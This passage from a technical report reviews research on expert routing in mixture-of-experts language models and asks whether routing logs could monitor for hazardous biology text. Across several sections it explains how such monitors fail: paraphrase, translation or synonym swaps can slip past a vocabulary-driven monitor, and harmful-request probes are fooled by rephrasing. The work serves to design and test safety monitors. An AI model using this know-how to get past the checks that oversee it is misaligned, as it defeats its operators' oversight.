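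In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reached much the same conclusion with their own models. Their main model has 32 experts per MoE layer and selects two for each token. One expert slightly preferred code and another slightly preferred books, but most had no preference among the sources of the training data. Routing did differ between human languages. Text in both simplified and traditional Chinese went more often to experts 5 and 16, while Japanese and Korean text went more often to expert 14. Xue and colleagues attribute these patterns to the identity of individual tokens.

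Results for OLMoE, which appeared in September 2024, were different. Many of its experts ran well above or below 12.5% on particular sources, and one expert in the first layer took nearly 100% of the tokens from arXiv. Tokens from C4, a broad crawl of the web, were spread much more evenly across experts. Muennighoff and colleagues applied the same measure to Mixtral and found its experts close to 25% on every source in every layer they examined. This rules out the choice of measure as the reason for the earlier result and shows that the two models differ.

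The sources in these tests, which are collections of documents, differ in layout and style as well as subject. An arXiv paper contains LaTeX markup that a newspaper article on the same discovery would lack. OLMoE's near-perfect specialist might be responding to markup and symbols, especially since it sits in the first layer, where routing depends most on the token itself. In layer 7, arXiv papers and GitHub code often used the same experts. Muennighoff and colleagues found that one of these experts tended to process units and measurements, such as "GHz", which occur in both sources. An expert that scores high on a scientific source may therefore not specialise in the subject matter.

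### A committee that serves every subject

Two audits from January 2026 measured how much of the work specialist experts do, rather than whether they exist. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine domains. One domain, biomedicine, included virology. They ran the questions through OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B and averaged the router weight each expert received in each domain.

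They then looked for experts that ranked among the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains, where $k$ is the number that the model selects per token. They kept those with the best combinations of high average rank and stable rank, and called them a "standing committee". Committees had two to five members in the layers they report in detail. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts held 70.5% of the routing weight. The top-$k$ sets of different domains overlapped by about 0.87 on average (shared experts divided by distinct ones), which means that two domains would typically share between seven and eight experts in a model that selects eight.

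This finding would make routing of little use to a monitor if it held for all text, but Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded the routing at the last token of each question, except where they state otherwise. In the usual layout of such questions, that token belongs to the cue "Answer:" whatever the subject is. The model is about to choose a letter, so similar routing is unsurprising. In OLMoE, which appears in both studies, the committees hold 30% to 44% of the routing weight at the end of exam questions, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues found fairly even use of experts over all the tokens of general web text. Load balancing should prevent two or three experts from dominating at every position. The committee therefore probably exists when the model is about to answer but is a poor guide to routing in the rest of the text.

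The experts in the committee affect the model's answers. When Wang, Xu and colleagues suppressed the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the share of correct MMLU answers fell from 39% to 12% for an early layer and to 3% for a late one, and in more than a third of cases the model gave no answer. They did not compare this with suppressing other experts that run equally often, so some of the damage may come from disturbing any frequently used expert. In a smaller analysis of individual tokens, question words such as "Which" went to the same committee members across domains, while chemical symbols and biomedical identifiers went to many different experts depending on context. The spread of technical terms is discouraging for monitoring, which depends on those terms going to the same experts consistently.

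### Experts that a subject uses and experts that matter

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, distinguish two properties an expert can have. The router selects a domain expert more often, and with more certainty, on one domain than on others. A driver expert has a large effect on the output, which they measure by disturbing the expert's routing score and recording how much the model's predictions change. They call experts with no marked preference general experts.

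General experts accounted for most selections in all three models tested (Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE), and only a minority of experts strongly preferred one domain. Driver experts had the most influence in the middle layers. Lowering the weight of domain experts or driver experts reduced accuracy, but the drop could be larger for drivers. In DeepSeek-MoE, accuracy at recognising emotions in dialogue fell from 60.8% to 55.6% with weaker domain experts and to 51.5% with weaker drivers. A record of selections shows which experts a model uses for a subject, but not which of them shape the answer.

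Hu and colleagues use three domains, which are television dialogue with emotion labels, MMLU questions and school mathematics problems. These differ in task and format at least as much as in subject, and biology is only a small part of one of them. Hu and colleagues also describe Mixtral as more specialized than the other two models, contrary to the earlier results. This is hard to accept because they score each expert by multiplying its selection rate by the router's certainty. A high score should therefore mark a specialist, but they cite Mixtral's unusually low scores as evidence of specialization.

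*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) uses a measure that avoids some of these difficulties. It sorts tokens into clusters and compares the mix that each expert receives with the average mix in its layer. A score of 0 means the two mixes are the same, so an expert doesn't score higher just for receiving more tokens. The number of clusters ranges from 10 to 5,000, so the measure can detect preferences for both broad subjects and narrow topics.

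### Preferences inside mixed experts

By autumn 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral test on a newer model and found individual experts with strong spikes on GitHub or arXiv. They warn against reading much into these examples. If subjects had dedicated experts, most expert-source pairs would have a ratio near 0 and a few would have a very high ratio. They say the distribution they saw across whole layers differed from this two-peaked pattern.

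In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the most convincing explanation of why both sides found what they did. They analyzed the individual neurons inside each expert rather than whole experts. For each neuron, they computed how much it adds to the layer's output on a given kind of text, based on its activation, the size of the vector it writes and the expert's routing weight. The texts covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, with 128 documents in each of nine groups. They used half of the documents to find the important neurons and the other half to check them.

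Among the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer, two samples from the same group shared 58% to 74%, and samples from different groups shared 15% to 24%. So the model uses different neurons for different subjects, but these neurons sit in experts that also hold neurons for other subjects. Zhou and colleagues call an expert "enriched" for a subject if the subject's share of that expert's single-subject neurons is larger than its share in the whole layer, by more than chance would explain. If medicine accounts for 10% of the single-subject neurons in a layer and 30% of those in one expert, the ratio of the two shares is 3.

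They then asked whether the router prefers these experts on new documents from the same group. It does, to very different degrees:

| Model | Experts enriched for a given subject | Extra share of selections on that subject |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16.2% | 26.0 points |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.4% | 20.7 points |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 18.1% | 19.6 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 13.6% | 19.2 points |
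| OLMoE-1B-7B | 17.5% | 13.5 points |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 23.3% | 3.7 points |

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 21 of the 128 experts in a layer are enriched for a typical subject. Their combined share of selections is 26 percentage points higher on that subject than on the other groups. This preference is substantial, but a search for one expert per subject will miss it because it is spread over many experts, each of which also processes other material.

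Part of the match between neurons and routing follows from the method, because a neuron's importance score includes how often and how strongly the router uses its expert. Across the six models, the median correlation between enrichment and routing preference ranged from 0.37 to 0.67. When Zhou and colleagues divided out each expert's use, it fell to between 0.16 and 0.38 but stayed positive in every model.

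Another of their results indicates how much the multiple-choice format of WMDP questions could distort a routing test. When the kind of content was the same, multiple-choice questions and free-form tasks shared only 35% of their important neurons on average, while two samples in the same format shared 61% to 67%.

### Training choices that raise or lower specialization

Mixtral's uniformity probably comes partly from how it was built. A developer can build an MoE model by copying the feed-forward network of a trained dense model into every expert and then training further. All experts start out identical, so at first it makes no difference which ones process biology text. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the experts stay close to this starting point. Xue and colleagues give the same explanation, though their evidence that Mixtral began as the dense model Mistral 7B is a social media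 post. Qwen1.5-MoE, which has by far the weakest preference in the table above, was also built from a dense model.

Mixtral also has very few experts. None of them can be used more than four times as often as chance, while the limit is eight times in OLMoE and sixteen in Qwen3-30B-A3B. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) proposes that when a model has only a few large experts, each must handle a wider range of material. The paper compared expert use on harmful and harmless prompts and used entropy to measure how widely the differences spread over the experts. Lower entropy means that fewer experts account for the difference. With no system prompt, the entropy for the top-ranked expert was 3.17 in Mixtral, 1.66 in OLMoE and 1.42 in a model that selects 4 of 32 experts. The prompts differed in general harmfulness, so the result does not concern subjects or hazardous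 knowledge, and Mixtral's dense origin could explain it equally well.

The best evidence on training comes from an experiment on load balancing by Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*. A common form of the balancing penalty is

$$N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, p_i ,$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that select expert $i$ and $p_i$ is the average probability the router gives it. Most open training software computed this within a micro-batch, the few texts that one group of chips handles at a time, and then averaged the results. Those texts often come from a single subject.

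Suppose a router sends each token to one of two experts, and there are two micro-batches, one all code and one all prose. If the router confidently sends code to expert 1 and prose to expert 2, $f$ and $p$ are both about (1, 0) within the code batch, so the penalty is 2 × 1 = 2. The penalty is also 2 within the prose batch. Over the two batches together, $f$ and $p$ are (0.5, 0.5), and the penalty is 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 1, the same as for a router that spreads every text evenly. Training therefore works against specialization only when the penalty is computed within each micro-batch.

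Qiu and colleagues trained models with both kinds of balancing. With balancing over micro-batches, no expert's selection rate exceeded 15% on code, mathematics or literature, and most experts had similar rates. With balancing over the whole batch, many experts exceeded 20% on mathematics. (Random selection would give each expert a rate of 6.25% in the smallest model and 2.5% in the larger two, so even the models balanced over micro-batches may have contained mild specialists.) Whole-batch balancing also improved the models. After training on 120 billion tokens, the smallest one scored 43.5 on MMLU, up from 41.6 with micro-batch balancing. Balancing over a small random sample of the whole batch worked almost as well, which suggests that the improvement came more from the variety of the texts than from their number. Because whole-batch balancing improves models with little overhead, developers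 have a reason to adopt it whatever they think of specialization. Several members of the team work on Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which shows the strongest preference in Zhou and colleagues' table.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a possible explanation in Proposition 2 of *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. They write each hidden state in a batch as $h_t = \mu + \xi_t$, where $\mu$ is what all the tokens share and the $\xi_t$ are differences that average out to zero. When the logits are small, softmax is roughly linear:

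$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\left(1 + z_i - \bar z\right),$$

with $\bar z$ the average of the logits. Averaged over the batch, the $\xi_t$ cancel, and expert $i$ receives a share of about $\frac{1}{N}(1 + (W\mu)_i - \overline{W\mu})$. This equals $1/N$ for every expert only if all entries of $W\mu$ are the same. Since only differences between logits affect routing, a perfectly balanced router must ignore whatever its batch has in common.

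In a batch of only biology papers, the shared part includes the papers' subject, so the penalty trains the router to ignore it. In a mixed batch, the subject differs between tokens, and the router can use it. Real training only partly satisfies these assumptions, because the penalty is a small addition to the main objective. Measurements on trained models partly agree with the theory. The router in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with such a penalty, suppresses the shared direction in its deeper layers, while Trinity-Mini, which balances its experts without one, has no such pattern. The two models were also trained with different optimizers, so the penalty may not be the cause of the difference.

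A developer could also train for specialization directly. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) added a loss that ties tasks to experts. It found that routing was diffuse under ordinary training, with or without load balancing, but that tasks clearly matched experts with the added loss, at similar accuracy. Someone building a monitor for an existing model often cannot find out how the developer balanced the batches, so they have to run the count on that model.

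### The one measurement on hazardous text

None of these audits used hazardous material. The exception comes from a method for removing knowledge, by Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. As a first step they counted expert selections on the biology and cyber texts that accompany WMDP and on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They did this in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. For each expert they calculated

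$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{harm}} - f_i^{\text{std}},$$

its selection frequency on the hazardous texts minus its frequency on the general ones.

Subtracting an expert's activation rate on general tokens from its rate on hazardous ones helps distinguish experts that prefer hazardous text from those that run often on all text. Suppose one expert runs on 60% of hazardous tokens and 58% of general ones, and another runs on 20% and 4%. Ranking by raw frequency on hazardous tokens would pick the first, although it runs almost as often on general tokens. Ranking by the difference would pick the second, which has a gap of 16 percentage points against 2 for the first. Jin and colleagues report that raw frequency does tend to select general-purpose experts.

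In every layer, they copied the eight experts with the largest surplus and added the copies to the model. Before any further training, the copies received 17% to 27% of the routing weight on the biology texts and 15% to 22% on the cyber texts. An equal split among all experts would have given them about 3% in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, which have 256 original experts per layer, and 6% in Gemma 4, which has 128. Routing on hazardous text is therefore far from uniform in these three current models. Each copy also competes with its original for the same tokens, so the originals probably had a somewhat larger share in the unmodified models.

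But the comparison is with general web pages, so the surplus could reflect biology as a whole, the style of scientific papers, or, for the cyber texts, the presence of code. Nobody appears to have published the comparison needed for monitoring, between expert selections on hazardous virology and on harmless virology of the same technical level and format. For example, an expert might run on 20% of hazardous virology tokens, 19% of ordinary virology tokens and 4% of web text. It would have a surplus of 16 points by Jin and colleagues' measure, enough to make it a candidate for copying. But its surplus over ordinary virology would be only one point, so an alarm based on this expert would go off for nearly every virologist.

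## Ruling out vocabulary as the explanation

Biology texts are full of biology words, so an expert that runs more often on biology may be responding to the words rather than the subject. Suppose an expert takes 90% of the occurrences of a few hundred technical terms, such as "plasmid" and "capsid", and 10% of all other tokens, whatever the text is about. If those terms make up 12% of the tokens in biology papers and 1% of the tokens in general web text, the expert's selection rates on the two are

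$$0.12\times 0.9+0.88\times 0.1=19.6\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.01\times 0.9+0.99\times 0.1=10.8\%.$$

An expert that responds to biology terms would look like a biology expert in a count of selections by subject. A monitor that relied on it would flag a textbook chapter that uses the terms and miss a dangerous explanation in plain language or in Portuguese. The monitor would also be pointless, because an operator who has the text can search it for the same terms using almost no compute.

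Xue and colleagues found a case of this in OpenMoE. Expert 21, the one with a slight bias towards code, turned out to favour "=", "and" and the line break, which are all frequent in code and mathematics. Other experts also received groups of similar words, such as "have", "has" and "had" for expert 30 and "can", "will" and "would" for expert 31. They then followed single tokens through many texts. The token "ed" ends words as different as "preferred" and "led", yet the router sent it to the same few experts almost every time. They concluded that routing depends on the token's identity and very little on its context.

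### The same word with another meaning

One way to test whether vocabulary explains the routing is to keep a word the same and change its meaning. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, used about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in both sentences of some pairs and different senses in others, as when one sentence is about carrying camping gear and the other says that sound carries over water. For each sentence, they asked the model to define the word in that context, and they wrote the opening of its answer up to the word itself. The model had therefore read the whole sentence before it reached the word in the answer, and the words just before the target were the same in every prompt.

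The six models they tested have between 8 and 256 experts per layer, so raw overlap is not comparable between them. If a model selects $k$ of $N$ experts, two random selections share $k^2/N$ on average. For two selections that share $o$ experts, Olson and colleagues compute

$$\text{score}=\frac{o-k^2/N}{k-k^2/N},$$

which is 0 at chance and 1 for identical selections. DeepSeek-R1 selects 8 of 256, so chance gives an overlap of 0.25, and sharing six experts scores 5.75/7.75, or 0.74.

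In all six models, the score was higher when the word kept its sense (p < 0.001). The difference was small, at most about 0.06 averaged over layers, which in DeepSeek-R1 would be less than half an expert out of eight. Even when the senses differed, the overlap stayed well above chance, though the identical wording before the target word probably raised it.

It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the sense of the word. Two sentences that use "bank" for a lender are likely to have other words in common, such as "loan", and those words also affect the hidden state. So the experiment is good evidence that context affects routing and weaker evidence that meaning does.

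The "apple" comparison in gpt-oss-20b, by Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, has the same ambiguity, since one text was about everyday life and the other about programming. They repeated it with a six-token sentence placed in an everyday context and in a medical one. Again the experts overlapped at first and diverged in the deeper layers. This is close to what a monitor would need, because the six tokens are identical and only the surrounding text is medical. But these are two hand-picked examples from one model. (In other work, Ye and colleagues found that even a colon takes different paths depending on how the text uses it.)

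Hayashi and colleagues measured how quickly routing changes as context changes. They took 20 pairs of programs that began identically and then split, and compared the experts selected wherever both programs had the same token. The overlap (shared experts divided by distinct ones) fell from 0.578 just after the split to 0.294 after 200 steps. In a model that selects eight experts, the number shared fell from about six to between three and four. That is still far above chance, so the token and whatever the two programs still had in common continued to have a large effect on routing after the context had changed.

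### Another word in the same sentence

Olson and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping the sentence and replacing the word. In a remark that someone's last show was "glorious", they replaced that word with either "splendid", which means much the same, or "notable", which doesn't. In all six models, the experts for the equivalent word overlapped more with those for the original than the experts for the non-equivalent word did (p < 0.0001).

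The result rules out a router that looks up each token in a fixed, arbitrary table, because "splendid" would then be no closer to "glorious" than "notable" is. But the router could still be responding to vocabulary alone. Language models give related words similar vectors before they process any context, so "splendid" may start out closer to "glorious" than "notable" does. A router that ignored the rest of the sentence could therefore still send "splendid" and "glorious" to similar experts.

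For a monitor, this means that replacing a technical term with a synonym would probably not remove the routing signal, and that a harmless text with related terms may produce much the same signal.

### Only the tokens that every subject shares

A third control removes the technical terms from the comparison. Zhou and colleagues found that different subjects use different neurons within the experts. To see how much of this came from vocabulary, they kept only the token types that occur in all 18 of their text samples (two samples for each of nine groups). This left 6 to 11 types, depending on the model, which made up 9% to 16% of the tokens. They then selected the most important neurons again, using only the positions where these types occur.

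If the differences between subjects came only from the words that the texts contain, they should disappear on words that all the texts contain. The table shows the share of important neurons that two samples have in common:

| Model | Same group, all tokens | Different groups, all tokens | Same group, shared tokens | Different groups, shared tokens | Gap kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 74.33% | 23.68% | 85.66% | 48.24% | 73.9% |
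| GLM-4.7-Flash | 69.72% | 18.74% | 75.03% | 32.97% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.13% | 16.33% | 71.67% | 28.82% | 86.0% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 57.77% | 15.23% | 73.62% | 36.27% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.18% | 19.52% | 72.67% | 30.48% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.40% | 19.25% | 72.76% | 30.05% | 90.6% |

In OLMoE, the overlap between different groups rose from 23.68% to 48.24%, so vocabulary accounts for part of the difference. But overlap within a group also rose, so the gap between the two shrank only from 50.7 percentage points to 37.4. The gap shrank less in the other models.

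These figures are for neurons, and Zhou and colleagues do not report the same control for expert selections alone. The result is still relevant to routing, because a neuron's score depends partly on how often the router selects its expert. The shared tokens are also unlikely to include anything technical. The nine groups include Chinese text and computer code, so the shared tokens are probably punctuation, line breaks and similar tokens.

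A comma in a medical text follows medical words, and attention carries information from those words into the comma's hidden state. The model could therefore process it differently from a comma in code because of the nearby vocabulary. The control shows that the difference between subjects extends beyond the technical terms, but those terms, rather than the concepts, may still cause it. Separating the effects of vocabulary and concepts requires texts that express the same content in different words.

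### Why OpenMoE looked different

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick believe that OpenMoE's routing ignored context because the model had not trained enough. Its main version scored only 26.2% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so it may not have represented subjects well enough for a router to use them.

However, Xue and colleagues compared versions of the model saved 200 billion training tokens apart. The routing of "ed" and "an" barely changed between them, even after a large cut in the share of code in the training data. If more training makes routing depend on context, we might expect it to change over that span. They also found token-based routing in DeepSeek-MoE but not in Mixtral, and again attributed its absence to Mixtral probably having started as a dense model.

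Hayashi and colleagues suggest instead that OpenMoE's results came from looking at a single layer. This seems unlikely to be the main reason. Xue and colleagues plotted only the third MoE layer, but they reported no significant differences between layers. The third MoE layer is also not early in the model, because only one layer in every six is an MoE layer, which puts the third somewhere between the 13th and 18th layers.

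The choice of tokens may also matter. "Ed" and "an" have much the same grammatical role wherever they occur, so context should have little effect on how they are routed. "Apple" and "carry" are harder tests. Insufficient training remains a plausible explanation, but no one seems to have tested it by training an OpenMoE-style model for longer. In any case, the later results come from larger or better-trained models, which are closer to those a monitor would have to read.

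### How the role of words changes with depth

Token identity affects routing most at the first layer because the hidden state has been through only one attention step by then, and each further layer adds information from the context. Olson and colleagues found that word sense had its largest effect in the middle layers. *The Expert Strikes Back* reports that OLMoE's router begins sorting tokens early, with a second, stronger phase of sorting by meaning in the middle layers.

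An analysis of DeepSeek-R1's seventh layer, also by Olson and colleagues, shows how strong the effect of the token can be near the start. They list the five experts that the router most often selected for various tokens as the model reasoned about a simulated laboratory task. "Wait" and "wait" are separate tokens, and their lists have only one expert in common. (The capitalized form usually begins a sentence, so context may contribute.)

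In some models, early routing depends only on the token by design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open model, explains that the first several layers choose experts with a fixed hash function of each token's vocabulary number instead of a learned router. The routing record from those layers shows only which tokens the text contains, so a monitor may as well ignore those layers.

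After the layers where context dominates, the last layers seem to respond to words again, this time to the next word the model will produce. Muennighoff and colleagues measured what share of each token type's routing in OLMoE went to each expert. This vocabulary specialization was higher in later layers, where it followed the token the model was about to predict more than the one it had just read. *The Expert Strikes Back* likewise found that late experts promote narrow sets of output words.

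Expert routing in a model's deeper layers can hide the subject of a prompt. In those layers of gpt-oss-20b, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found nearly identical expert use for a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon when the model was only reading them. They suspect this is because the model's answers begin with the same few tokens whatever the prompt, so its final layers prepare for the same output. The middle layers are therefore the most promising place to look for routing that reflects something other than vocabulary.

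*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports an exception. In a model with 1,024 experts per layer, "bank" in a river phrase and "bank" in a financial phrase had only 14.3% of their experts in common at each of the first two layers, and 33.3% at the third. This is a single pair of phrases, but it suggests that an unusual architecture can make routing depend on context from the first layer.

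### The same content in other words

Translation changes nearly every token and keeps the content. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, compared passages in English with their translations into 12 languages, using four models. For each passage and layer they averaged the router's weights over all tokens, which gives one share per expert. They then compared the English shares $p$ with the translated shares $q$ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

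$$D(p,q)=H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right)-\tfrac12 H(p)-\tfrac12 H(q),$$

where $H$ is entropy in bits. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two texts have no experts in common. With two experts, shares of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) give 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. (They also adjusted for the fact that routing becomes more concentrated in later layers.)

The divergence was high in the first and last layers and much lower in the middle, most clearly in Qwen3-30B-A3B. So in the middle layers, a passage and its translation go to similar experts even though they share few tokens. *RA-MoE* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on mathematics, logic and general knowledge questions in three models and six languages.

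Similar routing for a translation is not enough by itself, because a router that sent every text to the same experts would also produce it. Bandarkar and colleagues found that routing does differ between English medical instructions and general English passages. The difference was largest in the middle layers, though weaker than the difference between languages. They then listed the experts whose selection rate was at least 30 percentage points higher on medical or mathematical text than on general text, and those that passed the same threshold for any foreign language. No expert in any of the four models was on both lists.

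The medical experts might still have been responding to English medical terms or to the format of instructions. To test whether these experts were useful beyond English, Bandarkar and colleagues made three models more likely to select them in the middle layers while answering medical exam questions in 13 other languages. Average accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points. The gain is small, and the researchers tuned the intervention separately for each model, but experts that responded only to English terms should not have improved accuracy.

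The signal doesn't appear in every language. In Bambara, which all the models understand poorly, routing stayed far from English routing at every layer. Across languages, the closer a model's middle-layer routing was to its English routing, the better it understood the passages. The correlation between divergence from English routing and comprehension was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE, and between −0.40 and −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b.

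Rewording a text within one language may change routing more than expected. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took solutions to 30 competition mathematics questions, written by 60 different models, and ran them through three MoE models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the work. Solutions to the same question by different models shared only about 60% of these experts, roughly the same as solutions to different questions by one model. The way a solution was written therefore affected routing about as much as the question did. All the questions were mathematical, so the broad subject might still have been easy to detect, but separating hazardous virology from permitted virology also requires a distinction within one subject.

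### A test for a hazardous-biology monitor

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides a template for such a test, although it studied harmful requests in general and used the hidden states of dense models. Its probes were at least 98% accurate on texts from the datasets they were trained on. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases was nearly as accurate, usually above 95%.

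GPT-4o then replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless but kept the grammar. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the new requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased these requests, the figure rose to between 83% and 100% on the two datasets reported. The probes had largely learned how harmful requests are phrased. They had also learned alarming words, and flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to "kill" a Python process.

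Adapted to hazardous biology, the test could go as follows.

1. For each hazardous passage, write a harmless one with the same technical terms at about the same frequency, and with the same length and format. It might cover the history of a technique or the rules that govern it. WMDP-level material is enough, so nobody has to write real instructions.
2. Train a word-counting classifier on some of the pairs and test it on the rest. If it does better than chance, the two kinds of passage still differ in vocabulary and need more work.
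3. Run the monitor on new pairs and count how often it gives the hazardous passage the higher score. With 200 pairs, guessing gets about 100 right, and a result above 114 would be hard to put down to luck.
4. Paraphrase all the passages, replacing technical terms with everyday descriptions, and translate them into several languages. Run the monitor again without retraining it or changing its threshold.

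The harmless passages need the same paraphrasing and translation as the hazardous ones. Otherwise, a monitor that reacts only to French would appear to detect hazardous content.

The results would depend on what the monitor has learned:

| What the monitor responds to | Harmless passage with the same terms | Hazardous passage, paraphrased or translated |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | false alarm | missed |
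| The subject, virology | false alarm | detected |
| Hazardous content | no alarm | detected |

A translation test alone therefore cannot validate a monitor, because one that responds to all virology, dangerous or not, would pass. The medical experts in Bandarkar and colleagues' study may well respond to medicine in general in the same way. A monitor that fails on Bambara is a smaller concern than one that fails on French or Chinese, because a model that barely understands a language is also less able to give dangerous help in it.

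## Choosing what to record: single experts, combinations of features or paths, in the prompt or the answer

The simplest thing a monitor can record is how often each expert runs. It could also record which combinations of experts run on the same text, or a token's expert path, the sequence of experts that process it from layer to layer. It can record any of these for the prompt, the answer or both. Researchers disagree about which of them is meaningful, partly because they have measured different things.

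### One expert, one task

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee argue for looking at single experts. They claim that most experts have a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, which would explain why searches for a "biology expert" find little.

They ran OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 2 million tokens from the Pile, in pieces of 32 tokens. For each expert $i$ they gave every piece the score

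$$\max_x \; g_i(x)\,\|E_i(x)\| ,$$

where $x$ runs over the tokens in the piece. This is the router's weight times the length of the expert's output, so it measures how much the expert changes a token's vector. (An expert can run and output almost nothing.) They kept the 40 highest-scoring pieces. A language model read 20 of them, along with the words that the expert's output made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence label. A second language model then used the label to sort 20 new pieces, 10 from the expert's top 40 and 10 on which other experts were active.

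The result is an F1 score, which combines two shares. Precision $P$ is the share of the pieces matching the label that really belong to the expert, recall $R$ is the share of the expert's pieces that match the label, and $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. Most experts scored above 0.8, and those in Qwen3-30B-A3B often scored above 0.9. Some of the labels are very specific:

| Expert | What the label describes |
|---|---|
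| OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | Endings of chemical and biological words, such as "-amine" and "-ase" |
| OLMoE, layer 4, expert 3 | Patents and legal citations |
| OLMoE, layer 14, expert 59 | Rules of role-playing games |
| OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | Closing brackets in LaTeX |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 44, expert 12 | Provinces, counties and districts of Iran |

If one expert can specialise in Iranian districts, another might specialise in pathogens, and a monitor could simply count how often it runs.

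Herbst, Wermter and Lee also tested whether the labels predict behaviour on new text. For each of 30 experts in OLMoE, a language model wrote 20 short texts from the label alone. Each text had a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should make more likely. For example, in "the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room". In most cases the expert ranked first or among the top eight in its layer by direct contribution to the target word.

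OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so a place in the top eight means little more than that the expert ran and helped. But a random expert would run on only 12.5% of tokens, so the labels do predict selection. The control is less convincing, because the expert did not run in 80% of cases on texts written for other experts, while a random expert would not run on 87.5% of tokens. (This assumes one trigger word was checked per text, as the paper's procedure suggests.) The paper also calls the test "causal", which is too strong because the test doesn't remove an expert to see what changes.

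The larger problem for a monitor is that the labels describe each expert at its most active. An average expert in OLMoE runs on 250,000 of the 2 million tokens, and its label comes from 20 pieces out of about 62,000. A routing log records every token the expert runs on, including the large majority that had no influence on the label.

The LaTeX expert is a clear example. The mix of tokens it receives is close to the layer's average, but the words its output makes more likely are much more specialized. On the specialization score from *The Expert Strikes Back*, where 0 means the layer's average mix, the tokens routed to it score only 0.012 to 0.065, depending on how finely the tokens are sorted. The score reaches 0.349 for the words its output makes more likely. Knowing only that the router selected this expert therefore reveals little about whether the text contained LaTeX.

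Some labels also miss most of what an expert does. In OLMoE's layer 11, expert 5 was labeled as completing abbreviations because 11 of the 20 pieces of text contained "i.e.". The expert also completes file paths, web addresses and words such as "jungle". Its label had perfect precision but a recall of only 0.3, for an F1 of 0.46.

### Bundles of unrelated topics

Lasy and colleagues believe that such mixtures are typical. Their "superposed specialization hypothesis" is that an expert handles a collection of narrow, largely unrelated topics. They suggest that training tends to put unlike topics in the same expert because topics that rarely occur together can share one without interfering.

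Their main evidence is the finding that an expert's 20 most predictive sparse autoencoder features fall into about 11 groups rather than one. To get this number, they had a language model describe each feature and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters. If an expert's 20 features fell at random into 50 clusters of equal size, they would occupy an average of

$$50\left(1-\left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right)\approx 16.6 .$$

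Experts occupied an average of 11.3 topic clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. Two details of the method may push these numbers up. With 50 clusters, anatomy and diseases could count as separate topics, so even a purely medical expert might occupy several. Lasy and colleagues also assign each feature to only one expert, so an expert can lose features on its main topic to another expert. Neither detail seems likely to produce an average near eleven if each expert handled a single subject.

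A description of such an expert has to cover all its topics. Lasy and colleagues' method for writing one, RouterInterp, has three steps.

1. It finds the features that lead the router to select the expert. Let $\tau_i$ be the $k$-th highest logit among the other experts. The margin $m_i = r_i - \tau_i$ is positive when the router selects expert $i$. In the toy layer at the start of this report, which selects two experts and has logits 0.8, 2.0, −0.5 and 1.0, expert 4 has a margin of 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 and expert 1 has a margin of 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2. The contribution of feature $f$ to the margin is roughly $c_{if} = z_f\, d_f^{\top}\nabla m_i$, where $z_f$ is how active the feature is, $d_f$ is its direction and $\nabla m_i$ is the gradient of the margin. A feature ranks high if it contributes more on tokens for which the router selects the expert than on other tokens. RouterInterp keeps 45 features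 per expert.
2. For each feature, it collects passages in which the feature is active and the router selects the expert, and passages in which the feature is active but the router doesn't.
3. A language model compares the two sets for every feature and writes one description of when the router selects the expert.

Lasy and colleagues picked expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b at random. Its description lists bruises and other injuries, code and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

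To score a description, a language model uses it to judge 100 passages. The router selected the expert in 15 of them and never selected it in the other 85. These are the average F1 scores:

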